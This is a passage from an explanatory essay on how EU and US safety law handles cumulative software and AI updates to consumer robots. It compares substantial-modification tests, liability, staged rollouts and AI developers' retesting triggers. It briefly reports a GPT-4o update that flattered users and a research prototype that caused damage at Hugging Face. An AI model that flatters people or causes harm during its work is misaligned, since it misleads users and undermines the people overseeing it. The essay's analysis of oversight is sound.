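In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a change that Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the most consequential in a package of amendments. Guides written before then often give older dates. The main laws now apply as follows:

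| Law | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | 13 December 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report attacks | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems used on their own | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
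| AI Act: high-risk systems inside products | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has the most detailed rules on machines that learn, but it probably doesn't cover the floor robot. It excludes household appliances, and its preamble mentions washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. Mahler's *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024) notes that this exclusion leaves out some smart robots, while Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) lists the regulation among five sets of rules for consumer robots. Both may be right about different machines. A disc-shaped robot that sweeps floors is fairly clearly a household appliance, but a humanoid that helps a disabled person out of bed may not be.

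The floor robot would instead come under two EU laws from 2014, on electrical safety and radio equipment, which require the maker to assess each new model before sale. For later changes, companies and regulators consult the Blue Guide, the European Commission's non-binding handbook on product law.

### Who has to reassess the arm?

If the arm arrives on a new model, the maker has to assess the whole robot against safety requirements before selling it. Because the comparison is not with last year's robot, the law avoids the moving baseline that the US approval route for hip implants created. But the maker usually does this assessment itself and may reuse old results for the camera and the wheels. An engineer short of time could easily concentrate on the new part.

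The maker might instead send technicians to fit arms to robots it has already sold. Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022) sets out the Blue Guide's three conditions for treating a modified product as new. First, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee. Second, it must change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Third, somebody must make the modified product available. Adding an arm to a sweeper easily meets the first two conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether a company makes a robot "available" again when it modifies one a customer already owns.

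The European Union has set a higher threshold for robots that do fall under the Machinery Regulation. The maker must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A heavy arm that could tip the robot over would probably count, but a light arm that could pull a teapot off a table might not, because no guard or stabiliser would prevent that.

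Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment. A company that sold and fitted arms for other makers' robots would have to assess the modified robots. An owner who adds an arm for private use is exempt.

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), also contains a test for substantial modifications. It would not help here because it applies only to people other than the original manufacturer and excludes products that already have their own EU-wide safety law, such as almost anything with Wi-Fi.

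European Commission guidelines on this regulation place the burden on the person who made a change to show that it does not affect the whole product. The panel that reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX wanted much the same for aircraft.

### Who has to reassess a new AI model?

The answer depends mostly on whether the maker foresaw the change. CMS's *2022 Blue Guide* explains that software updates generally count as maintenance. An update becomes a substantial modification if, for example, it changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the maker did not anticipate in the first risk assessment.

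According to the preamble to the Machinery Regulation, makers should include foreseen software updates in their first risk assessment, so in principle a maker should either assess a new model in advance or reassess the robot when the model arrives. But a maker can't properly assess in 2027 a model that won't be trained until 2029. It could write in the first assessment that it expects to "improve language understanding", and later argue that it had foreseen everything the new model does.

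The Commission's official guide to the Machinery Regulation may clarify how specific the maker must be, but it is unfinished. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that by 11 November 2026 the Commission had published four chapters on subjects such as vibration and seat belts, but none on substantial modification.

A series of small updates can stay under both thresholds, as in the earlier example of ten updates that each raise the chance of injury by 10%. Under the Machinery Regulation, perhaps none of the ten would need a new guard, so none would count, and the definition has no rule for adding them together. The Blue Guide's threshold is lower, because any increase in risk can be enough if the update also changes the product in an unforeseen way. But the maker has to know about the increase, and most makers can't detect one of 10%.

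The Machinery Regulation requires the maker of a machine that learns to design its controls so that the machine cannot act outside its defined task and space, and so that people can always correct it. The machine must also keep a record of each version of its safety software for five years after that version is uploaded. After an accident, an investigator could use this record to compare the current version with much earlier ones. However, a maker that does not classify its language model as safety software might not have to record it.

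An outside body has to check a machine only in certain cases, such as when a system that keeps learning performs a safety function. If an AI model plans a robot's movements but a simple circuit stops the motors, the maker can probably assess the robot without an outside body.

The AI Act has a similar test for high-risk systems. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider defined in advance do not count. But AI inside a product is generally high-risk only if that product's safety law requires an outside check, so the test probably would not cover the floor robot's model.

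EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the July amendments took most of the high-risk rules for AI in machinery out of the AI Act, so that makers would not have to meet two overlapping sets of requirements. The Commission must write equivalent rules into the Machinery Regulation, and the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* requires them to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission drafts them, nobody can tell whether they will deal with accumulated change better than the current rules do.

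The Cyber Resilience Act will set a lower threshold, but only for security. According to Prighter's *Recital 39*, an update can be a substantial modification if it increases the level of cybersecurity risk. An update that let other companies' apps steer the robot might well qualify. Sorena's *FAQ item index* adds that under draft guidance from March 2026, makers of products sold before the Act fully applies must be able to show, if a regulator asks, that later updates are not substantial modifications, which would at least make them write down their reasons.

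### Paying for harm and reporting it

Under the new Product Liability Directive, a person injured by the robot can claim compensation if it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, whether one upgrade made it unsafe or ten small ones did so together.

A maker can normally avoid liability for a defect that appeared only after sale. As the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* explains, that defence fails if the cause was an update, a missing update or a substantial modification within the maker's control. The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), would have required courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. The final directive added the product's ability to acquire new features.

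Osborne Clarke notes that software now counts as a product, so the company that supplied the AI model could be liable too. Courts can presume a defect if the maker does not produce the relevant evidence, so makers have good reason to keep records of old versions.

A maker can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That argument would not excuse a company that never tested the arm near a teapot. The directive's main weakness is that it works only after somebody is hurt. Robots sold earlier also stay under the old rules, unless someone substantially modifies them later.

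Two reporting duties already apply. The General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to notify the authorities without undue delay when they learn of an accident that caused death or serious harm to health, even if temporary. This duty covers robots with Wi-Fi, which the regulation's test for modifications does not, but it excludes near misses, such as a pot of tea that lands beside a child.

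Since September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers to report severe security incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send an initial warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. A maker would clearly have to report an attack like the one in 2024, when intruders shouted through Ecovacs vacuums, but might not have to report a flaw like the one Azdoufal found in DJI's servers, because he was not an attacker and reported it himself.

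### What must an American maker do?

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most household products but does not approve them before sale. It can set mandatory standards, usually only where voluntary ones are not good enough, and it can seek recalls. A company must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that could create a substantial hazard.

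*The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) reports that the CPSC had not finalised a mandatory standard for AI robots by March 2026. The agency's rules are written for products that stay much the same after they leave the factory, although it has acknowledged that AI products may not. So no federal safety rule would require the maker to reassess the robot's arm or its new AI model, and nobody outside the company would have to examine either before an accident.

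Children's products get more attention, but the required testing would not cover a change to the AI in a toy. Makers must have an outside laboratory test these products, and test them again after any change that could affect whether they meet the federal rules. Those rules cover dangers such as lead and small parts. Replacing the language model in a talking bear would not change its paint or buttons, so the bear would need no new test.

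American courts can still hold makers responsible, but a product-liability lawyer writing on Mondaq asks what counts as the "design" of a robot whose behaviour changes after purchase. The injured person would need to know which version of the AI model was running at the time, and the maker may be the only one with that record.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes much closer to looking at the total. In its 2017 guidance, the agency tells makers who change a medical device to compare the new version with the last one it cleared, and to consider every change since then. Small changes therefore count together until a new clearance resets the baseline.

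Since 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a series of changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan describing the planned changes, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks makers to compare the modified device with the unmodified one, explain how one change might affect another, and describe the effect of all the changes together. Another company that later claims its device is equivalent may compare it only with the version the FDA originally cleared, not with one changed under the plan, which prevents one of the ways the chain of hip implants grew.

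Ingold would like home robots to have similar plans. A maker could, for example, get permission to increase a robot's lifting capacity from 500 grams to at most 700, with a set test at every step, and would have to apply again to go further. Small steps could not get past such a limit, because it applies to the total. One drawback is that the CPSC, which oversees thousands of kinds of product, would have to pay many more engineers to review plans. Another is that a plan cannot include upgrades that nobody has thought of yet.

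### The rule for cars outside the United States

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates to vehicles. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, and many other countries use it, but the United States does not. A carmaker must have a process for managing updates, which an approval authority inspects and certifies for up to three years at a time. If an update affects a system the authority has approved, the carmaker must go back to it before releasing the update.

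The regulation also requires carmakers to identify which other systems depend on the one they are updating, and to record whether an update adds or alters functions compared with when the vehicle was registered. That baseline stays the same through every update. If a car could keep its lane but not change lanes when it was registered, automatic lane changes still count as an added function, even if last month's version had them.

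However, the carmaker makes the comparison. The authority checks that the carmaker has a sound process and reviews the updates the carmaker refers to it. If a carmaker wrongly decided that an update affected nothing important, it could still send the update out, and the error might remain in its files until the next inspection.

### Comparing each version with the original

A maker can use a fixed baseline even if no law requires it. It can keep a few original robots, put old and new versions through the same tests, and set a limit on the total increase in risk. If the limit is 50%, four upgrades that each raise risk by 10% would pass, because together they raise it by 46%. A fifth would take the total to 61% and trigger a full reassessment.

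Feng and colleagues' simulations support this approach, except when the original is poor. A careful maker would therefore compare each update with both the original and the best version so far.

This check takes fairly little work, since the maker mostly repeats tests it already has. But it doesn't work for abilities that the original product lacked. The original floor robot had no arm, so the maker needs another standard for the arm, such as a maximum force.

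### Testing functions together

One test can cover many pairs of functions at once, so a maker doesn't have to test each pair separately. Ten functions that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible settings, but six well-chosen settings include every on-off combination of every pair. Thirteen include every on-off combination of any three functions.

There is good evidence that this would find many software faults. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined how many conditions had to coincide to trigger known faults. In the recalled medical devices whose records had enough detail, one or two conditions were enough to trigger 97% of the faults. The figure was lower for a web server (70%) and a browser (76%), but no fault in any system they studied needed more than six conditions.

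Household robots are harder to test this way because many of the conditions are outside the product. Testing the camera with the apps would not reveal the danger to a sleeping dog unless someone thought to turn off the lights and put a dummy dog in the hall. Testers also have to recognise a bad result, which some of OpenAI's testers failed to do with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Releasing an update to a few homes first

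A maker can also send an update to a small part of the fleet first and decide in advance what would make it halt the release. Suppose an update causes one injury per 10,000 hours of use. In a fleet of 100,000 robots that each run two hours a day, it would hurt 20 people a day. If the maker sent it to only 1,000 of those robots, it would cause about one injury every five days, with a 95% chance of at least one within 15 days. If the maker halted the release at the first injury, the update would usually have hurt one person instead of hundreds.

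In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers without this precaution. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, including many in hospitals and airports. The company already let customers delay major new versions of its software, but not smaller, more routine updates like this one. Afterwards it began releasing those in stages too.

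The stages have to last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI's flattering update went from its first users to everyone in about a day. No practical trial period would reveal harm that takes years to develop, as with the ASR hip, or a 10% rise in injuries. The people in the first 1,000 homes also take a risk on behalf of everyone else, so in fairness the maker should at least ask them first.

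A stopping rule also has to allow for chance, since some people will trip over even a perfect robot. If a maker runs a separate check each day with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 15 days is 54%, and the maker may start ignoring alarms. Statisticians have methods for repeated checks that keep the overall chance of a false alarm low, but the maker has to choose one before the release begins, before anyone has a reason to dispute the result.

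### Limits that software cannot change

The best evidence for any of the five checks is probably the Therac-20, which had the same software fault as the Therac-25 but hurt no one because it had protective circuits.

The invented laundry robot weighs 30 kilograms. If its motor couldn't drive it faster than 1.15 metres per second, its kinetic energy would stay just below the assumed danger level of 20 joules. No later update could exceed that limit, so the maker would not have to notice that seven small increases in speed had added up.

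The engineers would still need to account for everything else that affects the energy. For example, if the robot carries 10 kilograms of wet washing at the same speed, its energy rises to about 26 joules. To stay below 20 joules with that load, it could go no faster than 1 metre per second.

A fixed limit also makes a product permanently less useful. A robot with a weak arm can't help somebody out of a chair, and the maker can't relax the limit remotely if it turns out to be too strict. Still, for dangers such as crushing and collisions, a fixed limit is the only one of the five that works even if the maker overlooks the problem.

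### Sharing reports of accidents

Accident reports become more useful when companies pool them. Suppose ten makers buy the same robot arm from one supplier, each has 10,000 robots in use, and the arm causes one serious injury a year per 50,000 robots. Each maker has less than a 2% chance of seeing two or more of these injuries in a year, enough to suspect a pattern. Someone who receives all ten makers' reports has a 59% chance.

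Pooled reports are how Australia's register flagged the ASR hip and how NHTSA found its pattern in the Autopilot crashes.

The EU's current system shares less than this. Manufacturers send accident reports to national authorities through an online portal. According to the European Commission, those authorities then decide whether to issue a wider alert, and the public sees only an extract. A rival company using the same arm might never hear of the first injury. Ingold wants an American system that also covers near misses and unexpected behaviour, but says it is unclear which agency would run it.

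Companies have reasons to report as little as possible, because lawyers may use the reports against them. A maker that looks hard for accidents will also seem more dangerous than one that doesn't. Accident counts mean little unless makers also report how many hours their robots ran.

### Security fixes that cannot wait

Most of these checks take time, which can be dangerous if somebody is already breaking into robots. Testing a fix in 1,000 homes for 15 days would leave the other 99,000 open to attack for at least that long. A legal reassessment could take longer, and a small company might put off a fix to avoid paying for the reassessment.

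The Cyber Resilience Act does not treat a security update as a substantial modification if it is meant to reduce risk and does not change the product's intended purpose. This exception is sensible, but a maker could be tempted to add new features to an update and call it all a security fix. A security fix can also cause accidents, for example by slowing the signal that stops the arm.

Makers could handle this by releasing an urgent fix immediately, on its own, and including it in the next comparison with the original version. The fix would reach people quickly and still count toward the total change.

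### When do AI developers test again?

AI developers face the same problem in deciding how much a model may improve before they repeat their tests for dangerous abilities, which can take months. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic had to consider a full new assessment once a model's results on automated tests had improved as much as they would from a fourfold increase in "effective compute". Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic also had to consider one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and similar improvements.

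The policy compared each model with the last one that had gone through the full assessment, so small steps added up. Four upgrades that each raised effective compute by 35% would bring the total to 3.3 times the original, below the limit. A fifth would bring it to 4.5 times and trigger the tests. None of the European definitions of substantial modification works this way.

The policy that replaced it in February 2026 relies more on regular reports. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it updates the analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. Unlike a test of a single update, regular reports cover accumulated change however small the steps are. But a model that improved by 10% a month would be 33% better by the next report if it came after three months, and 77% better if it came after six. Anthropic also decides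 for itself which models are "significantly" more capable and so require an earlier update.

A robot maker could use both kinds of trigger and reassess the whole robot when the total change passes a set limit or after a year, whichever comes first. For AI developers, the time limit also has to cover models used only internally. If OpenAI's rule had been to retest only before a public release, it would never have applied to the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.
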